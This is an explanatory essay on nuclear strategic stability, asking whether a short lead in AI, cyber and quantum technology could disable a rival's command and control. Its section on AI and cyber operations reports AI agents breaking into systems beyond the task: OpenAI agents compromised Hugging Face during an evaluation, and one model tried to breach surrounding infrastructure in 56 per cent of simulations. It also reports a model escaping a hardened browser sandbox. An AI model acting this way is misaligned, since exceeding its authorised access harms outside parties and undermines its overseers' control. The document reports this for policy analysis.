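# Strategic stability when a temporary lead in AI and quantum technology could disable a rival's forces

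## Deterrence, secure retaliation and the argument about temporary leads

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It works when every potential attacker expects the harm from retaliation to outweigh anything it could gain by attacking. Strategic stability exists when rival powers deter each other and none has an incentive to strike first or escalate to nuclear use. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI), cyber operations (attacks on computer networks) and quantum technology (computing, sensing and communication that exploit quantum physics) have raised the possibility that one state could disable a rival's nuclear forces without destroying them. The state ahead, the leader, might hold that ability for only months or years before its rival, the laggard, caught up. Such a lead could tempt the leader to start a war before its advantage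 disappeared, or the laggard to start one before the leader attacked.

### Why retaliation has to survive the first blow

A threat to retaliate deters only if the attacker expects the victim's weapons to work after the attack. American officials took more than a decade to absorb this. In 1953 the United States had 1,169 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union 120, according to Michael Gerson's history of the idea in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), but Washington feared a surprise attack that would nullify the American advantage before anyone could use it. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of 1950, had warned that two large atomic forces might incite war instead of deterring it if a surprise attack could do this. Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) convinced many strategists that deterrence required weapons that could survive an attack. It was published by the RAND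 Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Its vocabulary came from elementary physics, where an equilibrium is called stable if it recovers from a disturbance and delicate if it does not.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two situations in which opponents are equally armed (Schelling, 1980). Two gunfighters in a Western can each kill the other, but only the one who shoots first will do it, so both have a reason to hurry. Two states with well-protected missiles have no such reason, because each can destroy the other no matter who shoots first.

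The second pair has secure retaliation, or second-strike capability, which is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack. A disarming first strike is an attack meant to take that ability away. It need not destroy every weapon, so long as the attacker can tolerate retaliation with the weapons that survive.

Having more missiles helps the defender more than one might expect. Schelling supposed that a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter, and that each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the state owns 200, the enemy must fire a little over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it owns 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it owns 800, more than 2,400. Protection matters as much as quantity, since 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of surviving. These estimates assume that the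 attacker must hit the weapons one at a time.

### Strategic, crisis and arms-race stability

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin 2026) points out that strategists have never agreed on one definition of stability, although most definitions involve mutual vulnerability. Some governments use "strategic stability" to mean little more than peaceful relations. According to James Acton's chapter in Colby and Gerson, much of the Chinese literature treats balance and symmetry as part of the concept and therefore doubts that it fits the unequal relationship between China and the United States. The definition given above follows *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin 2026), in which stability exists when rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. Its two parts are crisis stability, which concerns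 incentives to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability, which concerns incentives to build up forces in peacetime.

Schelling illustrated the first with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot, and either may fire in what both would call self-defence.

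A small game makes the point exact. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack *h*, being the victim of one −*h*, and a simultaneous attack 0. Let *P* be the probability that the other side attacks when it has no good reason to, through error, irrationality or a motive nobody guessed. Attacking then yields *h*(1 − *P*) on average, and waiting yields (1 − *P*) − *hP*. Waiting is the better choice as long as

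*P* < 1 − *h*.

If a surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, each side will tolerate up to an even chance that the other will attack. If it is worth nine-tenths as much, any risk above one in ten makes attacking the better choice, and the other side can make the same calculation, so it attacks too. To make fear build gradually in this model, Schelling had to add warning systems that make mistakes. A side that feels threatened then requires less evidence before it fires, which makes it more likely to fire on a false alarm and gives its rival reason to require less evidence too.

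Anything that makes a disarming attack more likely to succeed raises the expected value of attacking and reduces how much suspicion the two sides can tolerate. Schelling drew the counterintuitive but correct conclusion that a state can gain by visibly limiting its own ability to launch a surprise attack. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary in the 1960s, made a similar argument when senators asked why the country should not want Soviet missiles to be vulnerable. He answered that the Soviets would consider attacking only if they believed they were open to attack themselves.

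Arms-race stability is the same problem over a longer period. Acton, in Colby and Gerson, gives the example of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who had been content with a modest long-range force until early 1962. He then learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. This appears to be part of why he sent missiles to Cuba.

Acton would limit "instability" to cases where a state acts from fear that its opponent will use nuclear weapons first. In the argument about temporary leads, this definition covers the lagging state but omits the leading state, which might strike, possibly without nuclear weapons, because it has a good opportunity that will not recur. The wider definition covers both states.

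Gavin has a more basic objection. Schelling's generation believed that military machinery could pull states into wars nobody wanted, and took 1914 and Pearl Harbor as proof, but historians now see deliberate political choices behind both. Acton replies to such critics that stability theorists never claimed weapons alone cause wars, only that once relations have broken down, much depends on whether either side feels pressed to fire first. The two positions are compatible, and together they imply that a gap in technology is dangerous only between states that already have a serious quarrel, which is why the gap between the United States and France causes little concern.

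Cold War theory assumed two rivals, but *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability* (Greitens, 2026) counts nine states with nuclear weapons today. They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. A force that is safe from one of them may be vulnerable to another.

### Submarines, mobile launchers, silos and bombers

*Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) lists five ways for states to protect a second strike: building more weapons than an enemy can destroy, hiding them, moving them, hardening them, and loosening control so that subordinates can fire. The main types of nuclear force combine these methods in different proportions.

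Ballistic missile submarines patrol underwater for long periods and rely on concealment. If an enemy cannot find a submarine, its crew does not need to fire early for fear of being destroyed first. Schelling thought such submarines reassured both sides, and suggested that the US Navy, while working hard on submarine detection, might also hope that the problem had no solution. However, submerged submarines are also hard to reach by radio.

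Mobile launchers are large vehicles that carry missiles out of their garrisons to dispersed positions. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, groups them with submarines as the most survivable forces a state can have. They generally give up some accuracy and payload. Sending them out in a crisis can look like preparation for an attack and raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

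Silos are hardened underground launch tubes for missiles. An attacker knows where they are but may need several accurate warheads to destroy each one. Because silos cannot move, they create pressure to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead lands. Trinkunas and Lin attribute much of the time pressure on American leaders to silo-based missiles, and argue that with a force based only at sea and in the air, leaders could wait until they had verified that strikes had hit.

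Bombers are easy targets on the ground but much harder to hit in flight, so the United States once kept some of its bombers in the air. In August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast, it raised the alert level at five bomber bases and dispersed aircraft from them.

### Command and control

Weapons that survive an attack deter nobody if no one can order their use. A 1959 RAND memorandum, *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, held that retaliation requires decision centres that survive the attack and a protected flow of information to and from them. Schelling's arithmetic may therefore not protect a state from an attack on its communications, because a force of 800 missiles presents 800 separate targets but depends on a single order.

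Command and control is the general name for the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which leaders direct forces. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, distinguishes the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons (NC2 in American usage) from the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people that make it possible (NC3). American doctrine divides the work into five functions:

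- Force management is the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces.
- Planning is the writing and revision of plans for using the weapons.
- Situation monitoring is the collection, assessment and circulation of information about forces, possible targets and events around the world.
- Decision-making is the review and consultation that precede a choice about nuclear use.
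- Force direction is the carrying out of that choice, including orders to stop an operation or to disable or destroy weapons.

The first two go on for years in peacetime, but the other three may have to be completed in minutes. Advisers brief the President on the likely results of a strike and on its legal and diplomatic consequences. According to the US Department of Defense, the command system links them in conference and handles any presidential order to strike. The process can fail at any of these points. Leaders may not know that an attack is under way, may be unable to confer, or may be unable to send their decision to the submarine.

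Force direction also includes the power to call a halt, so cutting the links can both prevent retaliation and leave armed units with nobody able to restrain them. The danger grows if a government has used pre-delegation, which authorises subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons if they lose contact with their leaders. In the Texas National Security Review roundtable that Trinkunas and Lin introduce, Michael Horowitz makes a related point about automation: the more confidence states have in their second strike, the less likely they seem to be to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

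The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command and control systems, according to Shanahan, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them, which specialists call entanglement. These systems are also changing quickly. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command and control, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to do so.

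### The argument in five premises

Published work already makes parts of the argument about temporary leads. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that the first state to build superintelligent AI would gain a "wonder weapon" able to override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command and control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today because an attacker cannot locate every launcher and submarine or destroy silos fast enough. It also argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, and that a state without comparable AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. Krause, Peh and Warren (2025), in *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese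 Technologies*, add quantum technologies to the developments that might disturb the balance. Ellison and colleagues describe how each side could be tempted to attack first. One government may judge that a first strike would now work, while its rival sees the same weapons arriving and considers attacking before they are ready.

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. A leader in AI, cyber operations and quantum technology could disable a rival's command and control and disaggregate its forces, breaking the links between sensors, commanders and weapons so that the units survive but cannot fight as one.
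2. The leader could do this without suffering unacceptable retaliation.
3. The lead would be short-lived, because the laggard would match the new capability or learn to counter it.
4. A short lead gives the leader a reason to act before it lapses, and gives the laggard a reason to act first.
5. Near-parity, a balance in which no great power has a lead large enough, for long enough, to be decisive, removes both reasons.

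The fourth premise covers both preventive and preemptive attacks. A state attacks preventively when it believes the balance will get worse for it later, and preemptively when it believes the other side is about to strike. The leader's motive is preventive. The laggard may have either motive, depending on whether it fears a capability still in development or an attack already in preparation.

Each premise can fail separately. A leader might disable a rival's army and air force and still lose its own cities to a few submarines with standing orders to retaliate, in which case the first premise holds and the second does not. A lead might last for decades, which would leave the laggard just as exposed but give the leader no reason to hurry. A short lead might not tempt the leader to strike if it could not be sure that a weapon it had never used would work. Even if the first two premises were false,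 a laggard that believed them could still strike because of them. And under near-parity, each side might be able to disarm the other by striking first, which would give both a reason to do so.

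## What it means to disable command and control and disaggregate a force

The first premise is that the side with the lead could disable a rival's command and control and break its forces apart. "Disable" covers four effects that are often conflated: killing or isolating leaders, blinding sensors, cutting or corrupting communications, and destroying weapons. These effects last for very different lengths of time and leave the victim able to do different things.

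### How long each effect lasts

A state that has settled the succession in advance can replace a killed leader within minutes. Isolating a leader works only until someone restores contact. In the meantime, subordinates can carry out the orders they already hold, which under pre-delegation may include orders to use nuclear weapons. How badly isolation paralyses a military depends on how it makes decisions. *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA* (Wuthnow, 2026) describes China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) as a party army with a culture of micromanagement from the centre, in which units must decide by consensus. Such a force would probably suffer more from losing touch with its high command than one that trains junior officers to act alone. But a government that knows it has this weakness has a reason to delegate launch authority before a war starts.

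A jammed radar works again when the jamming stops, but a destroyed satellite may take years to replace. A state without its sensors cannot follow moving targets, check whether its own strikes have hit, or see an attack coming. It can still fire at anything whose position it already knows, including every city. Losing sensors therefore harms a plan to destroy enemy missiles far more than a plan to retaliate. It also leaves leaders without evidence that no attack is under way. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, suggest that if the United States attacked Russia's early-warning satellites, Moscow might start the launch sequence for its long-range missiles so that it could fire them at very short notice if its radars then failed or detected incoming warheads.

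When an attack cuts communications, technicians can sometimes restore software in hours, but ruined equipment may take weeks to replace. Meanwhile the victim can use slower routes, such as older radios, landlines or couriers. Corrupted communications are harder to deal with because the link still appears to work. Forged or altered messages do harm until somebody notices them, and the victim may then distrust genuine messages too. Shanahan warns that adversaries could use AI-generated audio or video to fabricate statements by political or military leaders during a crisis. An attacker has reason to be careful about sending false messages, since officers who cannot tell real orders from false ones may decide to act.

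Destroying weapons removes them for the rest of the war, but those that survive work as well as before, provided that someone can order their use. The other three effects mostly give the attacker time. If the leading state silences a rival's nuclear command for six hours, it must destroy the weapons or extract a surrender in that time. Otherwise the rival's government regains control of its force, now knowing what the leading state was prepared to do.

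### Chinese doctrine on taking a force apart

The most detailed public account of disaggregation as a method of war comes from Chinese military writing. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a RAND study for the US Pacific Command, surveys PLA textbooks, journals and doctrine. PLA writers describe modern war as a contest between "operational systems" rather than between armies. An operational system is a network that commanders assemble for a particular campaign, with five parts: command, firepower strike, information confrontation, reconnaissance and intelligence, and support. Information links join these parts into a whole that is more effective than their sum, which PLA writers express as 1 + 1 > 2.

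System destruction warfare is the attempt to turn that inequality round. Once enough links fail, the network becomes worth less than the sum of its parts, or 1 + 1 < 2, and the enemy "loses the will and ability to resist". PLA authors drew this lesson from the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo War of 1999, which convinced them that an attacker can paralyse an opponent without annihilating its troops in the field. They recommend four kinds of target, in rough order of importance:

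- The flow of information comes first. Attacks on data links and important network sites leave each subsystem "information isolated".
- Essential elements are capabilities such as command, reconnaissance and firepower, without which the system cannot do its job.
- The operational architecture consists of the physical nodes that provide those capabilities. Engstrom notes that attacking it could take many successful precision strikes across a wide battlefield.
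- Time sequence and tempo refer to the cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation. If a launcher fails just before its order arrives, commanders have to notice the loss, find another launcher and begin the cycle again.

Planners must first find the bottlenecks by working out how much each component influences the rest, and AI might help with this. According to Wuthnow, the PLA is developing a related concept that uses big data and AI to assess an adversary's operational systems and choose targets within them. TRADOC (2025), the US Army's training and doctrine command, judges that the PLA has refined the details of the doctrine but kept the principle behind it.

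Having a doctrine does not mean the PLA can carry it out. Engstrom calls many of the systems in the PLA literature aspirational. According to War on the Rocks' summary of the Pentagon's 2025 report on China, limited combat experience and the 2024 reorganisation of China's information and cyber forces probably constrain its use of cyber and other non-kinetic weapons.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Disconnected by Design* (2025) calls the Chinese method a carbon copy of the American way of fighting in 1991. It describes two steps, first disaggregating the enemy force by attacking its networks and then striking the disconnected pieces with long-range weapons. American commanders still think this way. The Atlantic Council (2026) reports that countering an adversary's command, sensing and targeting networks has become a critical operational priority for the United States. Its list of targets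 includes sensors, communications nodes, command posts and the sources of information leaders rely on.

This doctrine is for conventional war and applies poorly to nuclear retaliation. An air campaign needs tankers, radar aircraft, fresh targeting data and many sorties in the right order, so it loses most of its power when the links between them are broken. Retaliation against cities needs a valid order and a working missile. A missile submarine that has lost contact with the rest of the fleet can do as much damage as before, if its crew has authority to fire.

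### The American answer: units that expect to lose the network

One way to prepare for an attack on a force's network is to make the force less dependent on it. *Disconnected by Design* proposes doing this through "disaggregated collaborative air operations". A command centre broadcasts objectives, target lists and intelligence to aircraft, which do not reply because a reply could reveal their position. A stealthy F-22 or F-35 serves as a local command post. Its pilot combines the broadcast with data from the aircraft's own sensors, and assigns tasks to older fighters and drones nearby over low-power directional radio or optical links. Many small groups can then attack at once in different places without having to contact the command centre.

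The magazine goes too far in claiming that this would make Chinese attacks on American networks irrelevant. The groups still need the broadcast, and they need forward air bases within reach of Chinese missiles, which the article itself lists as an unsolved problem. The concept is also only a proposal. The Air Force's official concept still gathers widely dispersed aircraft into coordinated "pulses", which requires the long-distance coordination that the PLA plans to disrupt.

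*More than Half the Battle* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argues that the United States is unlikely to recover the information dominance it enjoyed after the Cold War and should aim for "degradation dominance". This means fighting well enough with damaged systems while inflicting proportional damage on the other side's. Units would train with disrupted communications, use loose peer-to-peer command and act on delegated authority. China and Russia might struggle to match this because their command structures are centralised. It could also strengthen deterrence, since a rival has less to gain from attacking networks if it doubts that the attack would paralyse American forces.

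Nuclear forces can copy only part of this approach. Missile submarines already receive broadcasts without replying. But giving a submarine captain the same local initiative as a fighter pilot would mean giving the captain authority to start or widen a nuclear war. Trinkunas and Lin list pre-delegating this authority among the changes states might make to guard against disconnection, and they expect such changes to reduce stability further.

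### What AI adds to cyber operations

Cyber operations can blind sensors, cut communication links and corrupt data before anyone fires a missile. They have depended on scarce specialists who may spend months studying one target. AI can work faster than people, find vulnerabilities they have missed, attack many targets at once, and adapt when a defence blocks the expected route.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an intruder make a system do something its owner did not intend, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the system's maker does not yet know about. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first it had rated "Critical" for cyber capability. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. In expert-led tests, it escaped from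 the protective enclosure of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's privileges to full control. In a separate test on recently disclosed flaws, it also found and used two zero-days.

The best public evidence on adaptation comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small and weakly defended company network. The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol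 never solved it. Within eight months, models had gone from breaking into a weak network to finding their own routes through a better-defended one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

Speed and scale depend partly on computing power. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* shows that on The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, older models stalled early however long they ran. The newest models made rapid progress once they had processed more than a million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. An attacker with enough computers can therefore keep a model working for longer and run many copies at once. A newer version of Mythos also solved a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which matters because military bases depend on power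 and cooling as well as on military networks.

AI models still fail most of the harder security tests. The security company Irregular tests them on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 per cent of "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the "Elite" ones. That success rate can be enough for a criminal, who can try another victim after a failure. But a state attacking nuclear command and control would need to succeed against nearly every important system at about the same time, on the first attempt. These public tests do not include a nuclear command network, and an attacker could not easily obtain a faithful copy of one to practise on.

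Defenders can use the same models, with the advantage of access to their own source code and equipment, and they can search for flaws and repair them in peacetime. OpenAI began reporting Astra's two zero-days to the maintainers of the affected software, and it offers vetted defenders wider access to its cyber models through a programme called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) explains that defenders needed this access because AI models had been refusing many of their requests. But a government that OpenAI does not trust will have to find its flaws with weaker tools, so a lead in AI may improve both the leader's defence and its attack. Repairing flaws is also slower than finding them, particularly in military equipment that has to stay in service around the clock.

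### Viasat, Iran and Venezuela

Three recent military operations included cyberattacks, but the public record is detailed for only one. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attack knocked out tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network owned by the American company Viasat and used by Ukraine's military, among others. The attackers wiped data from the modems' memory but did not damage the satellite, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The effects spread well beyond Ukraine, and operators in Germany lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. The attack cut communications when losing them should have mattered most, yet Ukrainian forces found other links and kept fighting.

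In June 2025 American bombers struck Iranian nuclear facilities in Operation Midnight Hammer, and in January 2026 American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Trinkunas and Lin note that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in both operations. The acknowledgement does not establish which systems failed, for how long, or whether the operations would have gone worse without them. Other causes are hard to rule out, since an air defence battery may also fail to fire because of jamming, stealth, a bomb or a frightened crew. In Israel's strikes on Iran, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, F-35s flew ahead of the main formation to map radars and missile sites, and Israel reported no losses.

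Ukraine, Iran and Venezuela had no nuclear weapons, so the attackers did not have to fear a nuclear reply and could tolerate partial success. Bombers can fly around one radar that stays on, but a disarming strike may fail if one submarine survives. The publicly known targets were also much easier than the nuclear command system of a major power, which its owner has spent decades preparing to withstand attack. Governments have reasons to advertise successes and conceal failures, so even a long list of successful operations would be a poor guide to the odds of success. The three cases do show that states are willing to combine cyber operations with force at the start of a campaign, and a nuclear power would have good reason to expect the same.

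### Entanglement

Many of the systems an attacker would want to disable in a conventional war also serve nuclear forces. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, uses the term "incidental attacks" for non-nuclear strikes on these shared systems that are meant only to weaken an enemy's conventional operations. Acton gives four reasons why the danger is growing. Non-nuclear weapons threaten command systems more than they used to, nuclear command relies more on shared equipment, cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the American system with fewer backups, and China, Russia and the United States all envisage such attacks in their war plans.

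Acton and colleagues trace three paths from an incidental attack to nuclear escalation. In the first, China or Russia might mistake American strikes on its radars or communications for the start of a disarming attack and disperse its missiles to protect them, which Washington could take for preparation for a launch. In the second, "misinterpreted warning", the United States mistakes a conventional attack on its sensors for the prelude to a nuclear one. In the third, which they call the damage-limitation window, Washington may believe that no nuclear attack is imminent but worry that it is losing the sensors it would need to find and destroy enemy missiles later. It then has a reason to act at once, before it loses them.

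An attack on American early-warning satellites could be misread in this way because they detect both nuclear attacks on the United States and conventional missiles fired at targets in Europe or Asia, in time for local defences to prepare. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines that Russia attacks such satellites so that its conventional missiles can get through defences in Europe. Officials in Washington would know that the satellites had failed, but not whether Moscow wanted to hit an air base in Poland or hide a nuclear launch, because both plans would look much the same in the first hour. Radars on the ground could settle the question, but they detect missiles later in flight and leave less time to decide. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 threatened possible nuclear retaliation for attacks on nuclear command systems. Acton considers the threat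 disproportionate and thinks that adversaries may dismiss it as bluster, which would be dangerous if the United States meant it.

Communications satellites raise the same problem. The United States' Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites carry both tactical messages for troops and strategic messages for nuclear forces, so an enemy trying to cut off the troops would also cut a nuclear link. The Space Force plans to put the two kinds of message on separate satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards $2.4B Contract for New Nuclear Command and Control Satellites* reports that Boeing expects to deliver the first two dedicated nuclear satellites by 2031, with initial operations by 2032. In mid-2026 the programme was still buying its mission-planning software, according to Space Systems Command's *Space Force advances Evolved Strategic SATCOM with Mission Planning Phase 3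 award*. Separation would remove a conventional motive for attacking the nuclear link, and an attacker would find it much harder to claim that a strike on a dedicated satellite was aimed at conventional forces. But sharing also protects conventional forces. Acton and colleagues suspect that China may be reluctant to disentangle its forces partly because this could weaken its ability to deter American attacks on the conventional ones.

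Cyber operations make intentions even harder to judge. Code planted only to collect intelligence can look like code meant to destroy, and AI could greatly increase the number of such intrusions. AI agents may also break into systems they were not told to attack. Path to Astra refers to an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. In later simulations without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. A military agent that behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol could enter a nuclear network that no commander had chosen to attack.

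The entanglement argument rests on reasoning about scenarios, since no two nuclear powers have fought a war of this kind. The closest real case is evidence against it. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine could not have followed the strike with a nuclear attack, so Russian leaders had little reason to see it as the start of one. They would have more reason to if the United States carried out the same strike. The argument is also stronger when one side has a known technological lead, because the other side then has better grounds for believing that an attack on its networks is the first step towards disarming it.

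### Air gaps, redundancy and older systems

Sceptics of the first premise reply that a cyberattack cannot reach much of a nuclear command system. Some networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Some equipment is so old that it runs on dedicated wiring and unusual software, which leaves an intruder with few ways in and little published information to use. Orders can also travel by many routes. Shanahan describes the American system as relying on ground, airborne, maritime, space and cyber systems, and Acton rates the airborne ones as the least vulnerable form of communication. In October 2010 an equipment fault cut off launch crews at a Wyoming air base from 50 nuclear missiles for nearly an hour, but the Air Force said an airborne command post could still have launched them.

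Redundancy protects command and control because an attacker has to block every channel. Suppose ten independent channels can carry a launch order and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each. The chance of blocking all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. With twenty channels, it falls to about 12 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of blocking all ten, the attacker would need about a 99 per cent chance of blocking each.

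This result depends mostly on the channels being independent. If all ten use the same software and the attacker finds a flaw in it, the chance of silencing them together goes back up to 90 per cent. AI that is good at finding flaws makes shared components more dangerous, and modernisation may add more of them as governments replace old equipment with standard digital parts. Acton finds too little public information to judge how the redundancy of the Russian and Chinese systems has changed since the Cold War.

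Air gaps have failed before. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and that many attribute to the United States and Israel, reached control systems that were not connected to the internet, but somebody had to carry it in, knowingly or not. An air gap therefore forces an attacker to rely on espionage, using agents or tampered supplies, and faster software speeds this up much less than it speeds up a remote attack. The attacker may also be unable to check years later whether the planted code still works.

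An attacker could use missiles against command channels that its malware cannot reach because they are air-gapped. Acton expects long-range hypersonic weapons to endanger radars, transmitters and satellite ground stations, and warns that future interceptors could also threaten airborne command posts. But missiles in flight can give warning that malware does not, and a government that sees them coming may send its launch order while it still has a working channel.

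## What quantum computing, sensing and communication could add

Quantum technology might help an attacker read or forge messages on a command network it cannot break into, or find a submarine it cannot hear by detecting the slight disturbance the hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. The technology's three branches are at very different stages. Quantum computers could break some kinds of encryption, but existing machines are far too small to do so. Quantum sensors already work outside the laboratory, though they are better at navigation than at finding submarines. Quantum communication can protect certain fixed links but is of little use for attack.

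### How Shor's algorithm breaks public-key encryption

Public-key encryption allows two parties to communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. Each has a public key, which anyone may see, and a mathematically related private key. In RSA, the oldest widely used system, the public key contains a large number *N* that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor *N* can work out the private key. In RSA-2048, *N* has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits. Elliptic-curve systems rely on a related problem and offer similar protection with much shorter keys, usually 256 bits.

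In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, explain the method with *N* = 77. Pick a number such as 18, raise it to successive powers and keep only the remainder after dividing by 77. The remainders run 18, 16, 57 and so on, and reach 1 at the thirtieth power, after which they repeat. Since 30 is even, one can write

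18³⁰ − 1 = (18¹⁵ − 1)(18¹⁵ + 1).

The left side is a multiple of 77, but neither bracket is, so each bracket must contain one of 77's two prime factors. Dividing 18¹⁵ by 77 leaves a remainder of 43, so the brackets are equivalent to 42 and 44. The largest number that divides both 42 and 77 is 7, and the largest that divides both 44 and 77 is 11. Some starting numbers fail, such as 15, whose powers repeat after five steps. Five is odd, so there is no halfway power to use. A random starting number works at least half the time.

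The difficult step is finding the sequence's period, the number of terms after which it repeats. With a 617-digit *N*, this would take an ordinary computer far too long. A quantum computer can put many exponents into superposition, a combined state, and compute all their remainders in one pass, but reading the machine yields only one result. A further operation, the quantum Fourier transform, is therefore applied first. It makes the possible results interfere with each other, so that those which reveal the period become likely and the others mostly cancel out. An ordinary computer then calculates the period from the result and uses it to find the factors of *N*.

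Symmetric encryption, in which both sides hold the same secret key, has no such period to find. The best general quantum attack on it is Grover's algorithm, which searches *K* possible keys in about √*K* steps. For a 256-bit key, this reduces the work from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to be feasible. This difference matters for nuclear command because armed forces can deliver symmetric keys by courier. American launch crews also check orders against sealed codes issued in advance, which Shor's algorithm does not reveal.

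The systems around the launch order are more exposed than the order itself. Elliptic-curve cryptography is used for software and firmware updates, the checks a computer makes when it starts up, and remote administration, according to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's quantum computing group. An attacker who can't forge a launch order might therefore still be able to forge the signature on a software update for the equipment that carries it.

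### The size of the machine required

Quantum bits, or qubits, are far too error-prone to run Shor's algorithm directly. Engineers therefore spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and correct errors continuously. The computing resources an attack needs depend on the number of logical qubits, the number of physical qubits in each, and the number of Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that take up most of the running time.

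Estimates of the quantum computing resources needed to break RSA-2048 encryption have fallen. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that it would require about 20 million physical qubits, and by 2025 Gidney had reduced this to under a million. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026), which recounts these estimates, presents circuits that also need under a million qubits but finish sooner. Other recent estimates are much lower because they assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses denser error-correcting codes that require more connections between qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine that moves individual atoms with laser beams. Pappalardo and colleagues, who mostly work for the French company Alice & Bob, use "cat" qubits, which are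 superconducting circuits that suppress one of the two main types of error.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | about 20 million | 8 hours | flat grid of qubits |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | flat grid |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | about 100,000 | nearly a month | up to ten links per qubit |
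| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | about 102,000 | 97 days | movable atoms |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | about 26,000 | about 10 days | movable atoms |
| Babbush and colleagues, April 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | flat superconducting grid |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | cat qubits |
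| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | about 1 hour | cat qubits |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | 2.7 days | flat grid |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | RSA-2048 | 3.2 million | 16 hours | flat grid |

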